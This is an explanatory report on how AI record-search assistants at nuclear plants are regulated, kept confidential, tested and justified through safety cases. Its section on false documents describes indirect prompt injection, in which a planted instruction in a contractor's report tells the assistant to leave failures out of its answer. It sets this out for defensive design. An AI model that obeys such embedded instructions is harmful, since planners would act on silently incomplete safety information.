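Britain sets goals and leaves operators to decide how to meet them. The law requires operators to reduce risks so far as is reasonably practicable, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to each nuclear site licence. Many of these conditions require "adequate arrangements" for subjects such as records (condition 6), management systems (17) or modifications to the plant (22). The operator designs the arrangements, and ONR judges whether they are adequate.

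A British planner would have the same practical duty as the planner at Unit 2, because conditions 23 and 24 require the site to stay within its operating limits and follow written instructions. A US plant often needs no further justification for its assistant once it has established that no specific rule covers it, but a British operator must still be able to explain why using the assistant for a particular job keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable. This broader duty does not set a minimum accuracy or guarantee that ONR will examine the assistant.

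Sellafield's DANI2 assistant searches for "relevant good practice", which is ONR's usual starting point for deciding whether an operator has done enough. If DANI2 misses a relevant standard, an engineer could write a safety case that ONR later finds inadequate.

Canada regulates much of this through the operator's management system. Power reactor licences require operators to follow the Canadian standard N286, which covers how they manage information, control changes, resolve problems and use experience from past events. Ontario Power Generation's assistants support several of these activities directly. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission therefore has reason to ask how the company controls the documents they use to answer questions, even though the assistants control no equipment.

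### What the international guidance adds

The British, Canadian and US regulators published joint principles in September 2024, in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. MeriTalk reports that the principles call for continuous monitoring, a modular approach, data integrity and clear documentation. These principles suit record searches. Continuous monitoring would include retesting the assistant after a change of model, and a modular design would let engineers test the revision filter separately from the model that writes the answer. But the paper only offers considerations for developers, so a plant would not break a rule by ignoring them.

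It also describes the pace of AI development as "somewhat antithetical" to the nuclear industry's slow pace of change. For example, the supplier of a search assistant may replace the underlying model several times between two refuelling outages, while the plant's procedure for using the assistant stays the same.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (NR-T-1.26) in September 2025. It covers AI systems from design to monitoring in use, and discusses data quality, human factors and graded approaches. It is a technical report whose recommendations represent experts' opinions rather than a consensus of member states. Under the IAEA's safety standards, which carry more weight, operators are already expected to control documents and to apply management requirements in proportion to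 safety significance.

Two other projects may produce more specific advice. In one, the NRC is working with French and German organisations on a method for using and evaluating language software in nuclear oversight. The US part covers classifying and analysing event reports, which are similar to what NIVA's Operating Experience Assistant searches. The method is mainly for regulators, but the NRC expects technology developers to be able to use it too.

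The other is RegLab, an international project that examined AI in plant operations. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* describes RegLab's call for working groups to develop good practice for assuring nuclear AI. The priorities include standards for testing and common labels for data. Common labels would help a search assistant filter records by unit and revision. One safeguard suggested in the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* is to check AI output against fixed rules. At Unit 2, a simple rule could block any answer about a time limit if the answer cites anything other than the current technical specifications.

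### Are the existing rules enough?

Some critics want rules written specifically for AI. In Fierce Network's *Unregulated nuclear AI is here*, the communications analyst Steve Saunders objects that the NRC considers its existing rules sufficient while acknowledging that it has none for AI. Both can be true, because a general rule can cover a new tool. Unit 2's 72-hour limit applies whether the planner got the number from software, a colleague or memory. Saunders also writes that other nuclear countries have updated their regulations for AI, but he names none. Britain and Canada, like the US, rely largely on general duties. The unnamed experts he cites call the situation dangerous without distinguishing AI that monitors the reactor core from AI that searches documents.

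A stronger objection is that a rule can apply to the use of a tool without anyone examining the tool. Dawn Addis, a California state assembly member, told The Markup that she had many unanswered questions about safety and oversight at Diablo Canyon. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society doubted that PG&E would keep to a narrow document search. US rules do not fully address either concern, because a plant can usually install an assistant without NRC review, no rule requires the plant to measure the assistant's error rate first, and the plant can often add new uses without telling the NRC.

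Under Appendix B, a plant's owner may delegate quality work to contractors but remains responsible for it, and the same holds when the owner buys software. Appendix B also follows a graded approach, in which the amount of control depends on importance to safety. The NRC does not approve every spreadsheet or search engine that planners use, and reviewing them all would leave inspectors less time for pumps and valves.

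This is a good argument against licensing every assistant, but it is weaker for answers that staff use in safety-related work. If the planner asked a colleague to look up the limit as part of that work, Appendix B would require the colleague to have suitable training, but an assistant can do the same task without anyone having tested it. Grading the assistant once, as office software, also gives a question about a manual's location the same grade as one about auxiliary feedwater.

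No one can be held responsible for an error until someone discovers it. At Millstone, the pump's repeated trips eventually led to the discovery of the wrong bearing. A missed condition report leaves no such evidence. Even when a planner catches a wrong limit, any condition report may record only a scheduling mistake. Plants could add a field to the condition report form to record whether an AI assistant supplied the information. NRC inspectors, who already review corrective action programmes, could then see how often such errors occur, and this would not require a new rule or a licence for the software.

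## How are plant records kept confidential and safe from tampering?

The planner's question about Unit 2 involves no confidential information, because US plants' technical specifications are public. Many other records carry legal or contractual restrictions, which affect where a model may run and who may query it.

### Security plans and other Safeguards Information

Safeguards Information is unclassified material about how a plant protects itself from attack and theft. Its release, even by accident, might compromise the security of nuclear facilities, according to the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008). Section 73.22 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Protection of Safeguards Information*) lists examples such as alarm layouts, patrol routes and the arrival times of response forces. The category also includes lists of vital equipment in security plans. A public report can therefore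 describe an auxiliary feedwater pump, but a security plan that lists the pump as vital is restricted.

People may see Safeguards Information only if they need it for their work, have had an FBI criminal history check and have been judged trustworthy. The computer that processes it must not connect to any network that unauthorised people can reach. For an assistant, this applies to the model, the index and the chat logs. Diablo Canyon's tool is open to 1,300 workers, so it could not hold Safeguards Information unless all of them met the conditions for access.

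Most plants will find it simplest to keep Safeguards Information out of the index. Each page must carry a marking at the top and bottom, which software can look for, though OCR may miss a faint stamp on an old scan. If a page gets in anyway, the plant would have to delete the file, the page's chunks and embeddings, saved answers that quote it, and backups, because the system must contain no recoverable Safeguards Information before it returns to general use.

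Records that are harmless on their own can also reveal sensitive information when combined. Before officials release a document from the restricted category, they have to consider whether someone could combine it with unprotected material to reveal Safeguards Information. An assistant makes this easier because it can gather scattered details about one part of a plant in seconds.

In June, the NRC (2026) proposed relaxing the computer rule. Staff could view Safeguards Information on networked computers through a virtual desktop, which displays a document while the file stays on a protected server. The server would need the controls that the US standards agency NIST specifies for sensitive unclassified information. The change could make an assistant for security staff more practical, provided the model also ran on the protected server. The accompanying guidance would discuss disabling transcription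 and recording during calls about this material, which would presumably rule out AI note-takers.

The proposal was not yet final in late October. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the same executive order.

### Exports that never leave the building

Part 810 of the federal energy regulations controls exports of unclassified nuclear technology and assistance. The Department of Energy gives general authorisation for some activities and requires specific permission for others. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) notes that Part 810 also restricts sharing certain non-public technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. An assistant could therefore breach the export rules by showing a reactor design document to a foreign engineer at a US plant.

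The eCFR's *Appendix A to Part 810* lists the generally authorised destinations, which in September 2025 included Canada, France and Japan, but not China. Under the eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, a person from an unlisted country may still receive technology while working at an NRC-licensed facility if the person is lawfully employed and meets other conditions. This permission does not cover sensitive nuclear technology.

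A plant that uses an outside provider therefore has to ask where the people who can read its data are, as well as where the data is stored. An administrator in an unlisted country might be able to read data kept in Virginia.

Manufacturers also supply manuals on condition that plants keep them confidential. The contract determines whether a plant may copy such a manual into an index or send passages to an AI provider. A contract from the 1980s is unlikely to mention either, so the plant may have to ask the manufacturer.

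### Does the cyber security rule cover an office assistant?

Section 73.54 of the eCFR, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, requires plants to protect computers associated with safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. Plants must protect the integrity and confidentiality of the data, as well as the operation of the equipment.

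A document assistant on the office network will often fall outside this rule, but the plant has to analyse its systems to confirm that. The rule could apply if emergency staff came to depend on the assistant or if engineers connected it to a protected system. The plant would have to evaluate any change to the protected system before making it.

The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC in 2014 to narrow the rule's scope, and the NRC (2021) refused. The June 2026 proposal would keep the basic duty but remove about 19% of the controls in the NRC's guide to meeting that duty, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*. It would also end separate notices for cyber events. No plant has filed one, because plants report such events through the safety and security channels. Tampering with an office assistant's index might not be reportable through any of these channels unless it affected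 a protected function.

### Where can the model run?

| Location | Who could gain access to the data | Choice of models | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, with no outside connection | Plant staff, and anyone who gets physical access | Open-weight models that fit the plant's hardware | Staff bring in each new model and security fix by hand, at a time they choose |
| Private cloud | Also the cloud company's administrators, depending on the contract and encryption | Open-weight models, and closed models that the company offers there | Easier, and the plant may be able to keep a version it has tested |
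| Outside AI provider | Also the provider, which receives each question and the retrieved passages | The strongest closed models | Easiest, but the provider may withdraw a version before the plant has tested its replacement |

A plant can run an open-weight model itself. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so customers normally send their text to a server run by the developer or a partner.

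PG&E chose to run the search tool on hardware at Diablo Canyon, where Utility Dive reported that Atomic Canyon was installing Nvidia H100 processors. This avoids sending plant records to an outside model. However, the tool connects to six record systems and serves the whole site, so an intruder on the plant's network might still be able to reach it.

Ontario Power Generation does not allow sensitive regulatory data to be sent to clouds outside Canada. When it built its search system for rate-case filings, its main model provider offered image reading only through servers abroad, so the first design left out charts and figures. Later designs send them to a model hosted in Canada, which returns its findings as text. De Costa and colleagues describe this model as weaker at reasoning but good enough to extract information from images, though they do not report its accuracy. The main model receives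 only the text, so it is unlikely to detect a misread number. Still, the company uses the weaker model only for images, which avoids lowering quality across the whole system.

The company's researchers have also tried building a private model. Anwar, de Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Secure and Private Language Models for Nuclear Power Plants*, trained one from scratch on a single graphics processor. They used only the text of an open textbook on CANDU reactors, the Canadian design, without its diagrams and tables. After 20 passes through the text, the model produced some relevant terms, such as "Darlington", an Ontario plant, but its output often lost coherence after a few tokens. It could process only 256 tokens at a time, which is less than one chunk in the company's document search.

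The experiment shows that a plant can keep the whole training process in-house, but it doesn't show that the resulting model would be useful. Anwar and colleagues suggest starting from an existing small model next time. Training on restricted records would also create a new problem, because software can't reliably let some users see what a model has learned while hiding it from others. With retrieval, the records stay in an index where software can check each user's permissions.

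### How much quality does a private model cost?

In late 2026 the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so a US plant that avoids them will be further behind. Limited hardware also widens the gap, since the largest open models need far more than one workstation.

The gap probably matters little for reading a single specification. On the textbook questions at Los Alamos, OpenAI's open gpt-oss-120B did about as well as GPT-5.4. The gap matters more for long searches. In De Costa and colleagues' third design, the model writes its own search code, and they consider this viable with leading models but less suitable for weaker ones.

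A plant can use different hosting for different records, because the rule on Safeguards Information excludes ordinary outside services but most maintenance records are not Safeguards Information. Southern Nuclear's staff use Microsoft Copilot, and Ontario Power Generation used GPT-4o in its database comparison. Hwang and colleagues, who ran their examination model offline, argue that data rules exclude closed models from use at utilities however accurate they are, but these two examples show that the claim is too broad.

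A confidentiality review should consider the questions as well as the documents. If a planner asks an outside service how long Unit 2 is allowed to run with a particular pump dismantled, the provider learns that the pump is probably out of service, even though the answer is public.

### False documents and embedded instructions

Confidential records can still be altered. Suppose someone who can edit a shared folder changes "72 hours" to "7 days" in a copy of Unit 2's specification, and the indexing software picks up that copy. The assistant will retrieve the false copy and cite it accurately. This is harder to detect than the old handbook page because the false copy carries the current revision number, and it could mislead every planner who asks.

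An intruder could do similar damage without altering the text by changing a document's label or the list of current revisions. Shah and colleagues' test with outdated internet standards showed how much a model can depend on such a list.

The second risk is indirect prompt injection, in which the model treats text in a retrieved document as an instruction. The model receives the user's question and the retrieved passages as one sequence of tokens, and it can't always distinguish commands from material it should only read. A contractor's report might contain an instruction for AI software to leave certain events out of its answer. If the model follows the instruction, the planner sees a shorter list of failures and no sign that anything is missing.

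Malicious instructions are hard to screen out of plant documents because procedures consist largely of instructions. A filter that removed every command would also remove the steps that mechanics need. Developers can label retrieved text as reference material and train models not to follow instructions in it, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

The damage an embedded instruction could cause depends on what the software can do. If the software can only display text, the result is a wrong answer that a person may still catch. If it can also close condition reports or send messages, the instruction could change or leak records without anyone reading the answer. Ontario Power Generation's third design can run code, which de Costa and colleagues note requires a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems.

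### Controlling what goes in

The best protection against false documents is to build the index from the document control system, never from shared folders. The plant can also compute a cryptographic hash of each file when it approves the document. A hash is a short string calculated from the file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different string. The indexing software recalculates the hash and rejects the file if it doesn't match the approved one. This works only if people who can alter the documents can't also alter the stored hashes. Hashing also doesn't detect errors that were already in the document when the plant approved it.

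Admitting only controlled documents would make the assistant less useful for other questions. To learn whether a pump has failed before, a planner needs condition reports, which many people at a plant can write. The plant could keep these in a separate collection and show them with their authors and dates. The software would then take equipment limits only from the controlled collection, so it could not take a time limit from a false statement in a condition report.

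### Limiting what comes out

The index should store each document's access permissions with every chunk of its text, and the software should apply them before any text reaches the model. Telling the model to keep a passage secret is not enough, because the model may repeat anything in its input. The permissions in the index also have to match those in the records system. If a contractor loses access to a set of drawings in the records system but not in the index, the assistant will keep quoting the drawings to that contractor.

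Access permissions can make answers incomplete. Suppose three of a pump's five failure reports contain a manufacturer's confidential data, and a contractor who can't read those three asks for the pump's failure history. The assistant will find only two failures. It should say that it searched only records the contractor is allowed to read, so that the contractor knows to ask someone with wider access.

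Read-only connections limit the damage from embedded instructions. If the assistant's database account can read work orders but not change them, the database will reject any attempt to close one, whatever the model writes. The account should also be able to read only the tables the assistant needs.

Plants can also physically separate the systems that control equipment. Open Security Architecture's *10 CFR 73.54 Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* describes the NRC's guidance as a five-level defence. A one-way data link between levels has a transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so pump readings can reach the office network but no command can travel back.

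The same device can bring new revisions into an offline assistant without letting records out, but it will also let in false documents. Without such a link, staff have to update the index by hand. If they do this every Friday and an amendment shortening Unit 2's limit takes effect on a Monday, the assistant will give the old limit for four days. A plant that isolates its assistant to protect secrets may therefore get more outdated answers unless it also updates the index often.

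Logs help a plant repair the damage after any of these defences fails. For each answer, the log should record the user, the question, and the exact version of every passage retrieved. If an engineer discovers a false page, the plant can find everyone who received an answer based on it and check their work packages. The logs need the same access controls as the records they quote. The plant also has to keep them long enough. If it deletes logs after 30 days and discovers a false page 60 days after it was added, it can't trace the answers from the first 30 days.

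## How is a system assessed before it is put to use?

A US plant usually has to decide for itself what evidence it needs before using a record-search assistant. Published guidance and projects suggest nine assessment steps, though no nuclear project appears to have published results for all of them.

| Step | What nuclear projects have published |
|---|---|
| State the permitted use | Done in broad terms, such as PG&E's "copilot" rule |
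| Grade the use by consequence | Recommended only |
| Analyse what could go wrong | Partly done: Ontario Power Generation listed the causes of failures in its pilot and the risks of expanding it |
| Set acceptance criteria | Partly done: Ontario's index updates have to pass quality checks, but the company has not published the pass marks |
| Test on the plant's own records | Done on a small scale, with 30 prompts in Ontario |
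| Run a limited pilot | Done in Ontario, at Diablo Canyon and for NIVA |
| Approve | Done at Diablo Canyon and for NIVA, without published test results |
| Monitor | Partly done: Ontario's software logs its performance, and monthly checks are planned |
| Reassess after a change | Done for index updates in Ontario; recommended only for a new model or prompt |

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework from Idaho National Laboratory for choosing tests. It divides work on an LLM into preparing the data, developing the model, deploying it and monitoring it. In each of these four phases, evaluators check whether the developers built the system correctly, whether it works for its purpose, and how it compares with alternatives. Each check has an automatic and a human version, which makes 24 kinds of test. The framework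 has no pass marks or specific measures yet.

The laboratory used several of these kinds of evaluation on a small model that searches the NRC's public documents. Automatic scores and human judgements did not always agree.

### From permitted use to hazards

The description of a system's intended use must be specific enough to test, and a word like "copilot" is too vague. The plant could instead write: "Planners may use the assistant to find time limits in Unit 2's technical specifications. Before using a limit, they must open the specification and read all its conditions." Testers would then know which documents and questions to cover, and planners would know that the approval doesn't extend to pump histories.

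The standard a system must meet also depends on its permitted use. The National Reactor Innovation Center's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) describes a tool that retrieved engineering data and wrote a chapter of a safety analysis. Experts judged the chapter an acceptable technical first draft. That is useful if engineers will revise the chapter, but it wouldn't justify issuing it unreviewed.

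Boring and colleagues warn that no amount of evaluation can make up for a poorly understood workflow. A plant should therefore watch planners at work before it writes any test questions. If planners usually look up a limit after booking the mechanics, a late correction will be harder to act on than the plant assumes.

The NRC's work on software that monitors the condition of equipment offers a possible model for grading. Its graded approach considers four factors: how important the equipment is to risk, whether the software describes, diagnoses or predicts, how significant a failure would be, and how well proven the technology is. A question about auxiliary feedwater limits would rank high on the equipment's importance to risk and on the significance of a failure, even though the assistant only describes what a document contains. A question about where to find a training manual would rank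 low on both.

Next, the plant must work out how an answer could be wrong and what would follow. Engineers often do this with a HAZOP study, in which a team applies guide words to each step of a process. For "part of", the team might consider an answer that gives "72 hours" but omits the exception for steam supplies. For "other than", it might consider an answer that gives Unit 1's limit instead of the correct one, and for "late", a limit from a superseded revision. The team then looks for a protection against each error, such as displaying the whole specification or filtering by unit. NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, says further research is needed on whether HAZOP is useful for AI. For a narrow use like this one, the method at least makes the team think about omissions, which a list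 of wrong answers from a pilot may not include.

### How many questions are enough?

The plant should set its acceptance criteria before it sees any results. It needs to limit both wrong answers and how often the assistant may decline to answer, because an assistant could meet the first limit by declining every question.

Suppose the assistant answers a share p of questions wrongly, and the test questions are independent. The chance that it gets all n of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the error rate is below p, the plant needs enough questions to make this chance 5% or less:

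(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5%, 58 questions are just too few, because 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. With 59, the figure falls to 0.048. ASTM (2023), a standards organisation, publishes a standard for this kind of calculation, where a sample contains no failures. A plant can also allow a few wrong answers if it asks more questions:

| Wrong answers allowed | Questions to show a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
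|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | about 6,290 |

To show with 95% confidence that a system's error rate is below p, testers need roughly 3/p questions, all answered correctly. A perfect score on 30 prompts, the number used in the Ontario pilot, would show only that the error rate was below about 9.5% at that confidence level.

The 95% means that an assistant with an error rate of 5% or more would pass the test at most one time in 20. The probability that an assistant that has passed is good enough also depends on how good it seemed beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

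A test that allows no errors also rejects many good systems. An assistant with a true error rate of 1%, a fifth of the 5% limit, would get all 59 questions right only 55% of the time. If the plant asked 181 questions and allowed up to four errors, a pass would still give 95% confidence that the error rate was below 5%, and this assistant would pass about 96% of the time.

The plant can't keep retesting an assistant until it passes. An assistant with a 5% error rate has about a 5% chance of passing one 59-question test, but a 39% chance of passing at least one of ten. A vendor's report of a perfect score is weak evidence unless the vendor discloses how many tests it ran.

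### The nuclear industry's 95/95 criterion

*A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) gives a typical requirement for nuclear plants. In a loss-of-coolant accident, the metal cladding around the fuel must stay at or below 1,200 °C with a probability of at least 95%. To check this, engineers simulate the accident many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. With 59 runs, they can be 95% confident that the highest temperature they obtain is above the 95th percentile of all possible results. If that temperature is within the limit, the design meets the criterion, which engineers call 95/95.

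This method uses Wilks' formula, 1 − γᴺ = β, where γ is the share of results covered, N is the number of runs and β is the confidence. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) credits a German nuclear safety institute with introducing it to nuclear engineering in the early 1990s. With γ = 0.95 and N = 59, the calculation is the same as in the question test.

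The accident criterion is nevertheless a poor precedent for accepting a 5% error rate. It concerns what happens during an accident, and accidents are rare. Planners use an assistant every day, and at a site where they ask 200 questions a day, a 5% error rate means ten wrong answers a day.

Pál and Makai (2013), in *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis*, also criticise 95/95 in its original setting. They drew 59 random values from one distribution, recorded the highest, and repeated this 1,000 times. The highest values ranged from 22 to 132, so two honest analyses of the same reactor could differ widely. They add that 59 runs support other statements equally well, such as 98% coverage with 70% confidence. For an assistant, a perfect score on 59 questions gives 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, but only 70% confidence that it is below 2%.

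Pál and Makai propose testing such methods on a device in which 1% of the possible states break the limit. By Wilks' arithmetic, 59 random runs would have a 55% chance of missing all of those states. Questions about the combined fault at Unit 2, where a steam supply and a motor-driven train are both out, might also make up about 1% of what planners ask, so testers should include them deliberately.

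### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions staff will ask. Suppose a plant draws 299 questions from its search logs, and the assistant answers them all correctly. If 5% of the questions concern equipment limits, those 15 correct answers show only that the error rate on limits is below 18%. The plant therefore has to test each consequence grade separately. To show an error rate below 1% for limits, it needs correct answers to 299 questions about limits.

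Related questions make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose testers write 300 questions by wording each of 30 questions in ten ways. If the ten versions always succeed or fail together, the plant has really asked only 30 questions. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, a standard formula gives the effective number:

300 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) ≈ 55

That is too few to show a rate below 5%, let alone 1%. Plants face a similar problem when they accept commercial parts by testing a sample. EPRI's guideline for this covers the part's safety function and how uniform the batch is. Repeating a question is still useful because an agent may search differently each time, but the repeats don't count as extra questions.

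Errors in the answer key can hide a system's mistakes or make a good system fail. If testers copied Unit 2's limit from the old handbook page, they would wrongly mark "seven days" as correct. If the marking misses one wrong answer in five, the plant has to show an observed error rate below 0.8% to establish that the true rate is below 1%, which takes 373 questions instead of 299. The key can also cause correct answers to be marked wrong. If 1% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect assistant has only a 5% chance of matching it on all 299 questions.

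Testers can correct the second kind by checking every apparent failure against the controlled document. They should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct, because checking only failures would remove errors that count against the assistant and leave those that favour it. A language model can help sort the answers, but automatic scoring is unreliable, so experts need to make the final judgement on questions about limits.

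Testers of ordinary software concentrate on boundary values, such as 71, 72 and 73 hours for a 72-hour limit, because the program behaves predictably between boundaries. NCC Group points out that AI systems, by contrast, can fail on inputs far from any obvious boundary. Correct answers to a few hard questions therefore don't show that a plant's assistant will handle all the easy ones, so the plant needs to test it with random questions as well as difficult ones.

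### Pilot, approval and monitoring

A pilot can reveal problems that a test misses, such as planners who don't open the link. It should start with a few users, who still look up limits in their usual way and compare the results with the system's answers. Mercier and colleagues recommend that one team use the system after the pilot, followed by a wider release with formal rules.

They also propose three roles. A corpus steward looks after the documents and index, an evaluation steward maintains the test questions and scoring, and an operations owner decides on releases and responds to incidents. Keeping the evaluation steward separate from the operations owner matters because someone under pressure to release the assistant on time shouldn't also be able to remove awkward questions from the test.

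The approval should record the permitted use, the test results, the known failures, and the versions of the model, prompt, search software and index. It should also have an expiry date, so that the plant reviews the evidence again even if nothing seems to have changed.

The assistant can get worse after release even if the software doesn't change. NCC Group warns that AI performance depends on the mix of inputs. At a plant, that mix changes during a refuelling outage, when planners ask about equipment that is rarely taken apart at other times.

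Ontario's software records search scores, citations, response times and the number of tokens used. These can show that something has changed, but not whether answers are correct. Mercier and colleagues plan monthly checks of how well sources support the answers and how often the assistant declines to answer.

A plant could also have an expert check 60 randomly chosen answers a month and investigate if three or more are wrong. If the true error rate stayed at 1%, this would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate rose to 5%, the check would have a 58% chance of raising an alarm in the first month and an 83% chance within two. A plant that wanted faster warning would have to check more answers.

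### Reassessing after a change

Ontario Power Generation has the clearest published practice for checking a system when its documents are revised. Staff first load the revised documents into a separate copy of the index. They run a fixed set of prompts against that copy and put it into service only if it passes the quality checks. They also check for duplicates, missing labels and chunks of unusual length, and spot-check how the software has handled acronyms. Mercier and colleagues report that this reduced the number of updates that made the assistant worse, but give no figures.

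A fixed set of test questions makes it easy to compare versions, but a small set misses many faults. If an update caused wrong answers to 2% of all questions, a 30-question set would miss the problem about 55% of the time. The expected answers also have to be updated when the documents change. If an amendment shortens a limit at Unit 2 and nobody updates the expected answer, the check will reject the correct new index and pass the outdated one. For each revised document, the plant should therefore add at least one question whose answer has changed.

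Experts disagree about how much to retest after a model changes. NCC Group expects any change to a model's training to require complete revalidation, because the change can cause errors in seemingly unrelated areas. Boring and colleagues think a limited set of tests may be enough for a minor update to a well-established model. For questions about safety equipment limits, the stricter advice is safer, since the supplier decides what counts as "minor" and the plant usually can't inspect the change.

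A change to the prompt or chunk size can alter any answer, even though the model stays the same, so it also calls for the full test. A routine document revision affects fewer answers, so a check like Ontario's is reasonable.

Marking the full test would take an expert about 25 hours, at five minutes for each of the 299 answers. The plant can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same questions and reading only the answers that differ, but it will miss errors that both versions make. The plant also needs some new questions for each test, because developers who have seen the old ones may have tuned the system to them.

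### Building a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2021, researchers at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building safety cases for machine learning. One of the researchers, Richard Hawkins, spoke on the subject at the NRC's symposium in March 2026.

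The method has six stages. Developers define the model's role in the wider system, set safety requirements for the model, justify their data, justify how they trained the model, verify it on data they kept out of development, and show that it remains safe once it is part of the working system. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. If developers find a weakness during verification, they return to an earlier stage.

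York designed the method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers. A plant that buys a general LLM can offer little evidence about how the model was trained, because suppliers rarely disclose the details. But the plant controls the index and can apply York's data criteria to it. By these criteria, an index is incomplete if it lacks the manual for the new bearings, and inaccurate if it labels a superseded page as current.

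NCC Group identifies three claims that can support the use of AI in a nuclear system: the rest of the system can tolerate the AI's failures, other parts of the system will stop those failures from causing harm, and the AI prevents greater risks than it creates. The first claim would be hard to defend for Unit 2, because a planner may act on a wrong limit. The case below therefore relies mainly on the second.

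Its main claim is that planners can use the assistant to find Unit 2's time limits without making a breach of those limits more likely.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant takes limits only from Unit 2's current specifications | A software rule blocks other sources; testers put old pages in a trial index to check it | A wrong unit or revision label in the document control system |
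| Its answers include every condition that applies | No wrong or incomplete answers to 299 independent questions about limits | Real planners may leave out details that the testers included |
| Planners catch the errors that remain | The planning procedure requires them to open the specification; seeded errors in training show how many they miss | Busy planners may copy the number and skip the check |
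| Operators stop a job that exceeds the limit | They apply the limit from their own copy of the specifications | They may notice only after mechanics have taken the pump apart |
| The first four claims stay true | Version records, monthly checks and retesting after changes | A supplier may change the model without notice |

The third claim is the most doubtful, because people check less carefully under time pressure. If the plant finds that planners often skip the specification, the case fails as written, even if the assistant passed its own test. The plant could then have the software open the specification instead of showing the number.

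The main claim also compares planning with and without the assistant, so the plant needs to know how often planners get limits wrong without it. No published nuclear study appears to have measured this error rate.

### The NRC's tabletop study

The NRC rehearsed the review of an AI system in a tabletop exercise with the Argonne and Sandia laboratories. Argonne prepared a mock safety submission for a system that monitored equipment for purifying liquid sodium at an Argonne test facility, and Sandia developed a way to evaluate the submission (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025, *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*).

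The monitor combines a physical model of the equipment with probabilistic reasoning. Engineers first calibrate the model on past data. In use, the software compares the model's predictions with the sensor readings, treats any differences as symptoms, and ranks the component or sensor faults that could explain them from most to least likely.

In the first of two steps in Sandia's evaluation, reviewers judged whether the submission was ready for review, using four levels in each of five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. For performance, a test on a broad benchmark earns level 2, and a test on the specific task earns level 3. Level 4 requires a test with the end users and a strong account of uncertainty. On this scale, a good score on a reactor operators' examination would put a plant assistant at level 2. Ontario's pilot tested the actual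 task with nine users, but its small samples left too much uncertainty for level 4.

In the second step, reviewers examined the system's safety and asked for more information. Many of their questions have close equivalents for document search:

| Question about the monitor | Equivalent for Unit 2's assistant |
|---|---|
| How did the developers divide the data for training, tuning and testing? | Did the developers tune the search on any of the test questions? |
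| How does accuracy vary with each input? | Is the assistant worse on scanned pages, tables or particular systems? |
| What is the effect of removing a faulty sensor? | What does the assistant answer when the right page is missing from the index? |
| How do the developers set the threshold for detecting a fault? | How weak must the evidence be before the assistant declines? |
| How do staff decide when to recalibrate? | Which changes require a new test? |
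| How does the monitor fit in with maintenance procedures? | What must a planner do before using a limit? |

The question about thresholds needs a different answer for an LLM than for the monitor, which calculates probabilities that engineers can compare with known faults. NCC Group advises against treating an AI model's confidence score as the probability that its output is correct. A plant would do better to remove documents from a trial index and count how often the assistant declines to answer.

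The monitor's main safeguard, a physical model, can't be used to check answers from plant records. It can detect an implausible temperature reading, but it can't confirm that Unit 2's limit is 72 hours rather than seven days. Only the current licence can confirm that, so the system has to rely on document control instead.

Vilim and colleagues advise reviewers to focus on how staff will use a system, and note that the most accurate model may not make the safest system. An assistant that answers slightly fewer questions correctly but always displays the full specification could be the better choice for Unit 2. They leave to future work a method for deriving the required accuracy from the effect on safety. A plant needs such a method to choose between a test of 59 questions and one of 2,995. The NRC expects the final report to include evaluation options for various uses, but does not appear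 to have published it yet.

The American Nuclear Society reports that the RegLab project also produced a mock safety and security submission for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

### Can testing show a very low error rate?

The software reliability researchers Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing can't demonstrate the extremely low failure rates that some safety systems need. To show that severe errors occur in fewer than one in a million answers, a plant would have to test the model on about three million independent questions and find no severe errors. Experts would need 250,000 hours to mark the answers at five minutes each, and the supplier would have replaced the model long before they finished.

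A long run of right answers is also weaker evidence that a system will keep avoiding errors than people tend to assume. Suppose that, before the test, every possible error rate seems equally likely. After n right answers in a row, the chance that the next m answers will also be right is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 299 right answers, the chance that the next 299 will also be right is 300/599, or about 50%.

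NCC Group similarly concludes that testing an AI system can give some confidence in it, but can't feasibly demonstrate the reliability that safety systems normally require, partly because people have to review so many of the results.

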